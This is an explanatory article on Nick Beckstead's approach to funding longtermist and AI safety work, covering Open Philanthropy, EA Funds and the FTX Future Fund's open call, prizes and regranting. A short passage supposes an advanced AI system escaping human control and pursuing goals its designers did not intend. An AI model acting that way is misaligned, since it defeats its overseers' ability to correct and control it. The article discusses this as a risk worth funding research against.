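# Nick Beckstead's approach to funding longtermist and AI safety projects

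## How did Nick Beckstead decide what to fund at Open Philanthropy?

Nick Beckstead is a philosopher who became a grantmaker, funding work to reduce risks to humanity's future, including those from advanced artificial intelligence. He finished a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2013 with a thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, then spent almost two years as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Around 2014 he joined Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He led the creation of its grant programmes in science and effective altruism, and later oversaw much of its work on global catastrophic risks. In 2022 he ran the FTX Future Fund, which set out to give at least $100 million a year to longtermist projects and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

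Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Its members work on causes including malaria, factory farming and engineered pandemics. Beckstead got involved with its founders around 2009, as a graduate student. At first he spent his spare time on its anti-poverty work, helping to start American student groups for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. His thesis, however, defended what people now call longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most of the people who could ever live would live then.

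Beckstead gave a short version of his argument in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said that almost all the well-being of everyone who might ever live lies in the distant future. Humans have existed for a couple of hundred thousand years, but the Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million, and stars will burn for billions. A catastrophe that ended the species would lose nearly all of that potential, so even slightly reducing the chance of one is worth a great deal. The interview is Beckstead's only appearance in the podcast's guest list as of July 2026. It predates the Future Fund by more than four years, and is evidence only of how he thought at Open Philanthropy.

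People raise several objections to the argument, and some of Beckstead's answers were stronger than others. Some economists, for example, discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 1 per cent, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the far future has almost no weight. Beckstead accepted discounting as a rule of thumb for comparing similar investments over a few decades. He thought it no longer made sense once it implied that a billion years of utopia was worth less than a penny.

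Philosophers are more likely to object with a person-affecting view, on which we should help people who will exist anyway and give little or no weight to extra people whom our choices might create. On this view, the loss of a happy future harms nobody, because the people who would have lived in it never exist. Beckstead replied that, by the same reasoning, preventing a future full of people in torment would benefit nobody, yet few would call it worthless. Many people's intuitions suggest that we should count the bad extra lives and ignore the good ones. But then, leaving aside everyone now alive, saving the world comes out as a mistake, because the good future lives add nothing in its favor and the bad ones count against it. Beckstead admitted that his thesis barely discussed a repair of the view offered by the philosopher Chris Meacham.

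The practical objection that perhaps nobody can steer the far future matters more to a grantmaker. Beckstead replied that anyone who held this view would have to believe that thousands of people working on pandemic preparedness could make no difference to the far future. He took a milder version more seriously, which held that well-run institutions would do more for the long run than work on any specific disaster. He said this question came down to differences of degree.

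### Ranking the risks

Beckstead told Wiblin that to choose among global catastrophic risks, he would go down the list and estimate the expected harm from each, using his own rough probability that it would derail civilisation. Then he would ask how much money and how many very talented people were already devoted to each risk, and finally how much there was to do.

Beckstead ranked advanced AI and pandemics highest. He considered both among the risks most likely to derail civilisation, and he believed that Open Philanthropy was already the largest foundation funding work on either, which shows how few others were trying. They did less well on the last question, because a funder of AI safety mostly can't see whether the work is succeeding, as a funder of malaria eradication or asteroid detection can fairly easily. Beckstead still thought preparation could achieve something if one accepted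 some chance of transformative AI, or of devastating engineered pandemics, within a couple of decades. He funded work on AI because the possibility of it arriving that soon was serious enough to prepare for, though in 2017 he didn't think it the most likely outcome.

The ranking rests on personal probabilities, and Beckstead relied on a spreadsheet that Open Philanthropy had published some years earlier and that he still mostly agreed with. The method is therefore better for showing a judgement than for replacing one. Someone who thinks the AI risk is a hundred times smaller can enter that number and get a different ranking.

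Beckstead's former employer, now called Coefficient Giving, still chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (Coefficient Giving, 2025), which match his three questions. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that its staff had long acted mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures but now worked with many donors. Its giving has also grown. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) puts the total at about $7 billion since 2014, with another $2 billion expected in 2026, roughly half of it for global health.

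### Too few people to fund

Beckstead distinguished two kinds of danger from AI. In the first, people lose control of a very powerful system, which pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the second, the system does what its users want, but the users themselves are the danger, because a group with a lead in AI could gather power that nobody can check. Each danger can make the other worse. Beckstead told Wiblin that there is "a recipe for harm" if alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend) proves difficult while each side fears what its rivals would do with such power.

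Effective altruists had put most of their thought into the technical half of this, and Beckstead wanted more of them to work on what he called AI strategy. This meant finding a plan for how to proceed once somebody has built very powerful systems. The plan would have to deal with both dangers and be acceptable to the companies and states that would have to agree to it. When Wiblin asked where Open Philanthropy had trouble spending its money, Beckstead said it was "really struggling" to find people who could do valuable work on AI strategy. He could name no natural degree for the job, which called for sharpness, good judgement and an interest in how institutions and politics work. For technical safety, he suggested a residency at Google Brain, which he thought could get people into the field faster than a doctorate.

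Because of this shortage, his main request to the movement was that people go full time. He read a lot of biographies and had concluded that hardly anyone achieves something big as a side project. He thought too many effective altruists were discussing the problems online or earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). He wanted them to pick a piece of a problem and become expert in it.

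Beckstead did not want effective altruism to become a mass movement, at least not yet. Teach for America, which places graduates in American schools, can absorb thousands of recruits because each has an obvious role. Effective altruism had no such role for its most valued goals. AI strategy needed managers and operations staff as well as researchers, but it did not need 2,000 people. From a funder's point of view, good projects run out before money does, which explains why so much of his grantmaking went into building up the movement that might supply these people.

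### Targeted and broad bets

Beckstead called work on AI or pandemics a targeted (or narrow) approach, meaning one that is hugely valuable if a particular scenario comes about. A broad approach helps across many scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of. His standard example was better forecasting, of the sort the psychologist Philip Tetlock studies. Faster economic growth and better scientific institutions also count as broad approaches.

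Over the years he had moved towards more targeted work, partly because broad growth is less neglected, since every company that wants to succeed is already pushing for it. He had also become more confident in the case for focusing on AI. He had once suspected that better-informed people had a "secret argument" showing that AI mattered less than it seemed to, but he never heard one. He told Wiblin that the choice between broad and targeted work depends on how far one can trust a specific picture of what is coming. Someone who thinks the world beyond the next five or ten years is all unknown unknowns should favour broad work. He had come to think that some outcomes could be foreseen well enough to prepare for, though the arguments had survived years of discussion mostly among people who shared his outlook, which is modest evidence for that view.

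Beckstead found economic growth harder to judge than its advocates do, such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues for maximising its sustainable rate. Beckstead expected progress to follow an S-curve, rising and then levelling off. In that case, faster growth only brings a good end state sooner, and where humanity ends up matters far more than when it gets there. Speed then matters through its effect on risk. Faster growth reduces risks that build up each year the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having many nuclear weapons, because it shortens that period. But it also leaves less time to prepare for risks that arrive with a particular technological advance. Beckstead mildly favoured faster growth, partly because prosperous societies seem to him more peaceful and partly because he hoped powerful AI would remove many of the other dangers, a view he called very debatable.

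### What a decision looked like

Beckstead's fullest account of a funding decision concerns meat grown from animal cells. Open Philanthropy was looking for promising areas of science, and he worked with a scientific consultant. The scientists handled the technical material, while he assessed how much good success would do, how neglected the field was, and how likely the technology was to arrive by a given date. They spent what he guessed was a couple of hundred hours interviewing people in the field, comparing it with tissue engineering, and estimating the lowest feasible cost of making the product. They could not get that cost low enough, and scientists with no stake in the matter were very sceptical. Open Philanthropy put money into Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes from plants.

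Many effective altruists thought this was a mistake, arguing that a small chance of ending factory farming justifies a long shot. Beckstead answered that a funder who wants long shots should look for the best ones, and should look elsewhere when a project does poorly on tractability. He also told Wiblin that he was unsure the decision was right and that the critics had made him somewhat more optimistic about the technology.

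Beckstead could not yet say whether his grants had succeeded, though he thought he might be able to in a couple of years. He had recommended almost all of them in the previous year and a half, and they funded work that would not show results quickly, such as gene drives against malaria, brain imaging and the growth of effective altruism. Asked near the end of the interview for the worst thing about his career, he wondered whether funders achieve much at all. When he read lists of humanity's great accomplishments, most seemed to be the work of somebody "out in the trenches" with a new idea or a new organisation, and philanthropists seemed to have played a fairly limited part.

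### An early test with other people's donations

While at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead also managed two of the four funds in EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched in 2017 to let ordinary donors leave the choice of charity to an expert. By July 2018, each of his funds had made one grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival, and the EA Community Fund had given about $83,000 to the group EA Sweden. Their reported balances that April were over $1 million and almost $600,000, respectively.

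A member of the movement described all this on its online forum that July and suggested that donors hold back until things improved. The managers of the other two funds, also from Beckstead's professional circle, had made large payments and kept donors informed. The web page for Beckstead's fund had told donors that he was likely to keep backing newer organisations. But in April he had announced that he would pay out about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew, because he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm a badly vetted project might do by representing important ideas poorly, or by continuing after it had failed and keeping out something better.

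Beckstead replied on the forum. Most of what he wanted to fund he could fund through Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, so his attention had gone there. He regretted the wording on the web page, and agreed that a manager with more time would be preferable. He had also just recommended grants that would empty both funds. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, his report on that round, listed the following payments, made on 15 August:

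| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Community Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI safety) | $488,994 | |
| Founders Pledge (charitable pledges by entrepreneurs) | | $393,939 |
| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (training in reasoning) | $174,021 | |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 |

Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers. He suggested that recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time, for instance through childcare or better electronics, because they were much less short of funds than before. That is a thin rationale for granting $1.4 million of other people's donations, and one anonymous critic took it as a sign that the field had no room for more money. More than a quarter of the total went to CEA and 80,000 Hours, and Beckstead was a trustee of CEA.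 He had disclosed this, but a sole manager with no time for newcomers was always likely to fund people he already knew.

CEA was partly to blame, and admitted that it had given the platform low priority that year and should have been more open about it. Beckstead had first raised stepping down in April, and CEA (2018) also published his reasons. The plan was for him to use the funds, without spending much time, for good grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, but there were fewer of these than he expected. He recommended successors who could not make most of their grants by other means.

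In October, teams took over his two funds, and he stayed on as an adviser to both. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur, chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, and the donor Luke Ding chaired the other, now renamed the EA Meta Fund. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* promised three rounds of grants a year and said one reason for the change was that a team has a wider network than one person. In November 2018, the Long-Term Future Fund's first round under the new team gave $95,500 to four projects, some of them new. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) adds that the team had to pass over many promising applications because it lacked the time to assess them.

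## How did the Future Fund's open call work, and what did it produce?

In 2018, Beckstead told donors that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects. On 28 February 2022, he and his colleagues at the Future Fund invited anyone to send them proposals. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said that they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. Beckstead was chief executive, and the rest of the team was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had gone into finance to give his earnings away. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions.

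The team's main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of four ways of giving that could grow very large. An open call would take applications from anybody, regranting would give outsiders budgets to recommend grants from, and large prizes would reward finished work. The staff might also recruit founders for projects they wanted to exist, and they thought this recruiting could become their main focus for the year. They wanted each test to be big enough that a failure would convince them to try something entirely different.

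The Future Fund's team started with the open call and regranting because both were quick to set up and, if they worked, would produce a lot for little staff time. Both let other people cover the team's blind spots. The fund had no specialist in any of its areas, which ranged from AI and engineered pandemics to economic growth and relations between great powers. The team didn't know how many good projects each area held and preferred to find out before specialising. When a reader asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead said the two had a very similar worldview, and he hoped the new methods would launch projects that would not otherwise have happened.

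### Three weeks to apply

The fund published its areas of interest and a long list of projects it wanted someone to start, and ran a prize competition for additions to the list. It then publicised the call on Twitter and gave people three weeks, until 21 March, to fill in a form. Charities and companies could apply for any amount. Founders of new organisations sent a one-minute video following the guidelines of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Universities could add no more than 10 per cent for overheads, a rule copied from Open Philanthropy.

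One reviewer scored each application out of 10, and a second person read it. For most funded projects, at least two outside experts also gave an opinion. The fund aimed to decide on most applications within 14 days.

More than 1,700 applications arrived. In an update on 30 June, the Future Fund (2022) reported that it had funded 69 of them, or 4 per cent. It put the total at about $26 million in its summary and $27 million further down, without explaining the difference. It also published success rates by first score, which allow a rough reconstruction of the whole pile:

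| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| 4 or 5 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | under 1% |

The published percentages are rounded, so the two lower rows could be off by several grants, but the first reading still settled most cases. If the fund had immediately rejected everything that scored below 6, it would have eliminated four-fifths of the applications and lost roughly eight grants. The scores only show which projects the fund liked, so they are not evidence of whether the reviewers judged well. One reader of the update suggested waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had just made the cut with those that had just missed it, but the fund did not last long enough to do this.

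Biosecurity received the most, with 16 grants worth $12 million, compared with 15 grants worth $5 million for AI. SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire staff for work including screening synthetic DNA orders and building an early-warning system for outbreaks. The largest AI example in the update was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell's mathematics department to work on the theory of alignment. Some applicants took up ideas from the published list, such as Apollo Academic Surveys, which received $250,000 to collect academic experts' views and publish them for free.

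### The fund's own verdict

The Future Fund concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, though it still considered the return on its time and money reasonable. Its biggest disappointment was that few founders from outside effective altruism applied. The team had imagined "tech founder types who have read The Precipice", Toby Ord's book on existential risk, who would start something useful if the fund explained what it wanted and made applying easy. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working on the problems. A large majority of the rest had little to do with the fund's goals, and many looked as though the applicants had forced them to fit. Staff often found proposals too vague and would rather have seen a first draft or a prototype.

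The call did better at drawing ambitious proposals from within the movement, including some that the staff would not otherwise have considered. In biosecurity, it also turned up unfamiliar projects, such as research on better protective equipment, at about the rate the staff had hoped for.

But the work took about twice as long as planned. The fund decided a large majority of cases within about two weeks, but about 12 per cent, or some 200 applications, took longer, and 30 or so were still open on 21 April. Obvious rejections and acceptances went quickly, while borderline cases led to long debates. The team reckoned that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. If it ran another call, it would consider spending less time on borderline cases, asking applicants for more concrete plans, and having contractors or regrantors do more of the reviewing. It had no plans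 to run one in the following few months.

One reader of the update objected that three weeks was too short to test outside interest, because somebody with a full-time job and no friends in the movement would have had to hear about the call, think of a project and write it up before 21 March. Another reader, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and knew effective altruists, first heard of the fund in mid-April. On 17 March, an applicant at Berkeley was still asking for the foundation's full name and charitable status, which the university's research office needed before it could submit anything.

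The objection is a good one, and the many irrelevant applications do show that news of the call spread well beyond the movement. But the fund wanted to count people who could leave a job and start an organisation, and they are the least likely to do so at three weeks' notice. The deadline may also explain some of the vagueness. The call was a bold test of whether such founders exist, but it didn't settle the question.

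### Massively scalable projects

In the launch announcement, the Future Fund team asked especially for "massively scalable" projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. This follows from the shortage of people to fund that Beckstead had described in 2017. If good small projects are scarce, a funder with billions needs a few projects that can keep using more money without becoming much less effective.

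Applicants asked for a lot of money at once, sometimes tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the Future Fund wanted projects to start no larger than necessary and grow after showing that they worked. The fund probably caused some of the confusion itself, because it had set no upper limit, advertised its willingness to make big bets, and asked on the form how much each project could use per year "at maximum scale down the road". One applicant asked whether that meant revenue, grant money or the value of the social benefit.

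The fund's one clear example of what it wanted was the Atlas Fellowship, a grant that its staff chose themselves rather than finding it through the open call. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder launched the fellowship in April 2022 with the post *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, which offered about 100 talented teenagers a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had each contributed $5 million by July, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. The organisers could start with 100 students, see how they did, and then take many more.

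In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship ran five 11-day programmes for 111 fellows from 18 countries. The 2023 scholarship was $10,000. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.8 million, but the organisers closed the programme in November 2023. Vollmer gave three reasons in its *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders were now unlikely to support that. The programme had helped its fellows take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety.

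Because Atlas lost its funding, nobody learned whether it could have grown. Vollmer's second reason is more awkward for the fund because it concerns what the programme did for its existing students. Scholarships alone for 500 students a year would cost $25 million at the original rate and $5 million at the later one. Much of the programme's capacity to spend money therefore came from giving each student more, which did not necessarily do more good.

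### Paying people to change the fund's mind

The fund later tried prizes but never finished testing them. On 23 September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed the fund's views on AI. Beckstead had once suspected that there was a secret argument against worrying about AI, and such an argument could now win a prize. The fund wanted to learn whether prizes worked as a way of giving, and whether it was wrong about a subject on which it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

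The team would pay $500,000 to anyone who moved one of these probabilities of Beckstead's to a set threshold. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here roughly means AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

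The top prize of $1.5 million was for moving the first or third figure below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. The team acknowledged an obvious problem, which was that the judges had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the premise that AI is dangerous. It arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to review some entries and award any smaller prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld.

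Competition entries were due by 23 December, but the Future Fund collapsed before then, and Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes would probably never be paid. He pointed entrants to a replacement competition. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for it across six entries and accepted work begun for the original competition.

### Was the money doing harm?

While the fund was working through its applications, effective altruists were arguing about whether so much money was good for them. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) collects the main posts from that spring. In April, a forum member called CitizenTen wrote, "There's easy money to be had. And the vultures are coming." CitizenTen described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care, and chat groups devoted to gaming the applications. The $50,000 Atlas scholarship, more than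 most adults earn in a year, was a particular target. The evidence was hearsay, with no names or grants that anyone could check, but the money did give people a reason to pretend.

Other critics feared for the movement's judgement and reputation. They worried that people would come to believe whatever got them funded, and that lavish spending would put off the morally serious students the movement most wanted to attract. George Rosenfield raised both concerns in April, and in May Ben Kuhn argued that grift was a bigger risk than either.

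Beckstead replied on 10 May. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, agreed that spending too fast with too little oversight was a reasonable thing to fear, but rejected the impression that his team simply waved grants through. He said that a typical grant passed five checks:

1. A staff member or regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member looked for warning signs and, where necessary, had colleagues consider legal risks, publicity, harm to the community and interference with other funders.
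3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. A second staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone gave final approval after an independent review.

For regrants, the checks focused on possible harm. Beckstead said the small team could manage this because it relied on regrantors and more than a dozen outside advisers, many of them at Open Philanthropy. The checks are sensible precautions against dangerous or embarrassing projects, but they do less to screen out people with no interest in the cause, since a plausible applicant with a harmless project could pass all five checks.

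Beckstead also said that the fund had so far done little community building, the kind of spending that annoyed critics most. This is hard to reconcile with the Future Fund's figures from seven weeks later. By then it had given $132 million through all channels, and effective altruism was the largest area, with $34 million. That included about $14 million for CEA's conferences, student groups and other work. Some of those grants may have come after his post. Readers could not check his claim at the time because the fund had not yet published most of its grants. The researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out that this made specific criticism difficult. Bankman-Fried agreed, but wondered where the complaints about unnamed grants were coming from in that case.

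Rejected applicants complained that almost none of them were told why. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, replied that a fund with no time to explain its decisions could hardly claim to be making them well. Beckstead answered that harder cases had taken longer than two weeks, and that the open call would account for far less than $100 million. He also feared that angry applicants would post badly worded feedback on Twitter or threaten to sue.

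Sorting applications is easier than explaining each decision, so Huszár had not shown that the fund was contradicting itself. But several people had asked only for a standard reason chosen from a list. Wiblin, who had warned that proper feedback would slow down grants, conceded that this would probably be fine. A former interviewer at the recruitment company Triplebyte commented on the same Future Fund post that the company had sent every candidate feedback assembled from prewritten paragraphs and had found the fear of lawsuits much overblown. So many proposals were vague that a single stock sentence saying so would have helped a lot of applicants.

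MacAskill made a broader defence of spending that May. He took the worries about judgement and appearances seriously, and wanted funders to close weak projects and avoid extravagance. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He estimated that its wealthy supporters could give about $2 billion a year from investment returns alone, and that the Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022.

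He illustrated the case for quick experiments with a made-up example. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. The experiments cost $10 million and the discovery is worth an extra $20 million, so they pay for themselves. The funder would break even with one such success in every 200 grants. The example counts only the money spent, however. If CitizenTen was right to complain that easy grants change who turns up and what they say, the 99 failures also do harm.

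MacAskill also cited the open call's rejection rate of over 95 per cent as a sign that the bar remained high. That figure makes the fund look more selective than it was, because most of the applications were off topic. The fund accepted nearly one in five of the proposals that a first reviewer thought worth a close look.

The argument continued into autumn. A week after the AI prize opened, the newsletter writer Trevor Klee asked the fund to cut its giving drastically until it had a better idea of how to spend wisely. In *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* (Klee, 2022), he admired the fund's aims but thought that getting involved in effective altruism had become a great way to get "a large pot of money". His two examples were the AI prize and a competition with prizes of up to $13,000 for predicting which projects another organisation, Clearer Thinking, would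 fund with the Future Fund's money.

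## Did regranting find projects that the staff would have missed?

The Future Fund had hoped that its open call would attract capable people its staff didn't know, but it mostly didn't. Through regranting, the fund gave budgets to more than 100 outsiders and let them look for projects among the people they knew. By June 2022, the staff were more excited about regranting than about the fund's other methods.

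In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, published on the day the fund launched, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) explained that they were using regrantors because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, and people with other networks and expertise might. They wanted regrantors with good ideas that the fund would probably miss, and tended to prefer people without easy access to money. They warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would not get a budget.

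Venture capitalists had tried something similar. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023) reports that the investment firm Sequoia started a programme in 2009 that gives well-connected "scouts" $100,000 each to invest in start-ups. Asparouhova also reports that the Future Fund cited Fast Grants as the inspiration for its short application cycles. Fast Grants began funding Covid-19 research in April 2020 and made its first grants within 48 hours.

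### From recommendation to payment

The fund started a pilot with about 20 regrantors in late February and expanded it to more than 100 in early April. It set aside over $100 million for the trial, which would last until the autumn. Regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the bottom of the range.

A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and usually approved the grant within 72 hours. They largely left the regrantor to judge whether the project was good. Regrantors could back people they knew if they disclosed any conflict. Staff were less likely to fund organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

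The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and those who spent their budgets well could get more to give away. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the same projects. This rewarded regrantors for spotting good projects early, but also for guessing what the staff would like, which is a poor way to find projects the staff would miss.

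More than 50 other people served as grant recommenders. They could propose grants through a short form, and the staff gave their views some weight, but they had no budgets. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random. It wanted to try several versions of the programme, and it thought random assignment would cause less resentment over who was left out.

The fund's best example of how a fast decision could matter was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer soon, so a slower funder might have lost him. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down. He received $175,000 to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

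### Where the money went

The Future Fund's June update gives totals for each channel, from which one can work out the average grant:

| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | about $185,000 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | about $390,000 | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | about $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million |
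| All | 262 | $132 million | about $500,000 | 76 | $20 million |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The average regrant is misleading, because hardly any regrants were near that size. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, while 110 grants of under $50,000 totaled about $2 million.

The fund existed to test new ways of giving, but more than half its money went to 25 projects that the staff found themselves. The largest amounts were $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million for CEA and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Longview makes its own grants, so the fund regarded that payment as another experiment in regranting, this time through an organisation. The staff had expected the projects they found to be good but thought the best ones would mostly get funding elsewhere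 anyway, and by June they had seen nothing to change their minds.

Beckstead had ranked AI and pandemics above other risks in 2017. But AI projects received 29 per cent of the fund's grants and only 15 per cent of its money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants and put about a third of their money into the field, compared with 7 per cent for the staff. The shortage of people that Beckstead had described may explain some of this. A field made up largely of students and independent researchers can use many small grants, but few of its organisations can use $10 million.

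The largest AI regrant, $5 million, went to Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted to show that people could supervise AI systems by checking each step of their work, which might still be possible when the final answer is too hard to check. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks that summer. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

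In June it was too early to judge any of these by their results. The fund thought the founders its regrantors had backed looked impressive based on their track records, but it had not yet seen enough of their new work.

### How many regrants were really new?

The fund reported that a majority of its regrants seemed to be for opportunities the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about. It thought these were about as good as the projects it funded in other ways, and rated the programme better than expected at finding them.

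This figure counts grants, and two-thirds of the grants were for less than $50,000. Even if the staff had been unaware of all of those, they could still have known where more than nine-tenths of the money was going. Some of the larger recipients were not obscure. The staff described the AI Impacts survey as highly cited. Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, received a $1 million investment through a regrantor. It had also sent a proposal to the open call, where the staff counted it as a welcome surprise, so they would have come across it without the regrantor.

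A funder can also miss a project by turning it down. Regranting might help here too, if the staff trust a regrantor's judgement over their own. The fund estimated that about 80 per cent of the money went to grants that it would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. It offered this as evidence that regrantors weren't wasting money. But the estimate also suggests that regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects, since they seldom disagreed with the staff about which ones were good. Perhaps $6 million went to grants that depended on deference. That money was the most at risk of being wasted, but those grants were also where regrantors were most likely to correct the staff's mistakes.

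Neither estimate shows whether a project would have found money elsewhere. For example, the fund had made more than 30 grants to people developing their skills or changing careers, but one commenter on the update pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund was keen to receive such applications, at least from people who wanted to work on AI safety and similar problems.

More than half the regrantors had made no grants, so the results came from perhaps 50 people, some of whom had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund also found that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. A reader, Dominik Peters, asked whether this comparison included regrantors' time. Regrantors had taken over much of the work, and the fund was paying them for it. Another reader replied that the open call had probably taken more of applicants' time, which makes a fair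 comparison difficult.

The staff were assessing their own programme less than four months after the pilot began, and they planned a more systematic review for October. Parker Whitfill, the reader who had proposed comparing open-call projects on either side of the cut-off, had two more ideas for learning whether the fund chose well. The first came from research on courts, which often assign cases to judges at random, so economists can measure how having a harsh or lenient judge affects what happens to defendants. Because the fund had chosen its regrantors partly at random, Whitfill thought that it could study whether certain kinds of grantmaker, such as those who prefer large grants, get better results. The analogy is loose, because regrantors look for their own projects instead of being assigned them.

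Whitfill also suggested approving some grants by lottery. This would give the clearest answer, because only chance would determine which of those projects got funded, but the fund would have to turn down some projects it liked. All three designs would require someone to assess both the funded and the rejected projects a few years later. None of them would show whether the staff had already heard of a project. The staff could find that out just by writing down what they knew when each recommendation arrived.

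### Keeping the names private

Aschenbrenner said in March 2022 that the fund had no plans to publish a list of its regrantors. In the comments on the Future Fund's update, a reader called quinn asked for one, sorted by subject and with email addresses. Jeff Kaufman guessed that applicants would overwhelm anyone on it. Ryan Carey thought that people would game a public list, and that the list would make it easier for a single regrantor to fund something harmful. Applicants with a bad project can ask one regrantor after another until somebody agrees to fund it.

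A commenter called Gavin added that publicity would spoil a regrantor's social life, because any new acquaintance might be after money. One former grantmaker had told Gavin that flattery was partly why they left the job. But Gavin thought secrecy had drawbacks too, including favouritism and too little accountability, and that until then the open call had offset them by letting anybody apply. By the time of the update, the call had closed and the fund had withdrawn its public forms for recommending a grant or expressing interest. People with a good project but no connections had few ways left to reach the fund. Gavin suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with an application form attached. This would have given outsiders a way to apply while avoiding most of the objections to a public list.

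Asparouhova found that other funders with scouts were divided on whether to name them. Sequoia keeps its list private, while the Hypothesis Fund, which supports early-stage science, publishes one. Some of the people she interviewed worried that scouts would just give money to their friends. She doubted that scouts were more likely to do this than other grantmakers, because their reputation among their peers is at stake. This is a good argument for programmes that name their scouts, but a weaker one for the Future Fund's, because peers can't think less of a regrantor for a bad grant if they don't know who made it.

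### Regranting after the Future Fund

The most direct successor grew out of one of the fund's regrants. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, later built Manifund, a charitable funding platform that started a regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors. Manifund credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model, but it did not pay its first regrantors, partly because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. Manifund publishes every grant, with the regrantor's name and reasons.

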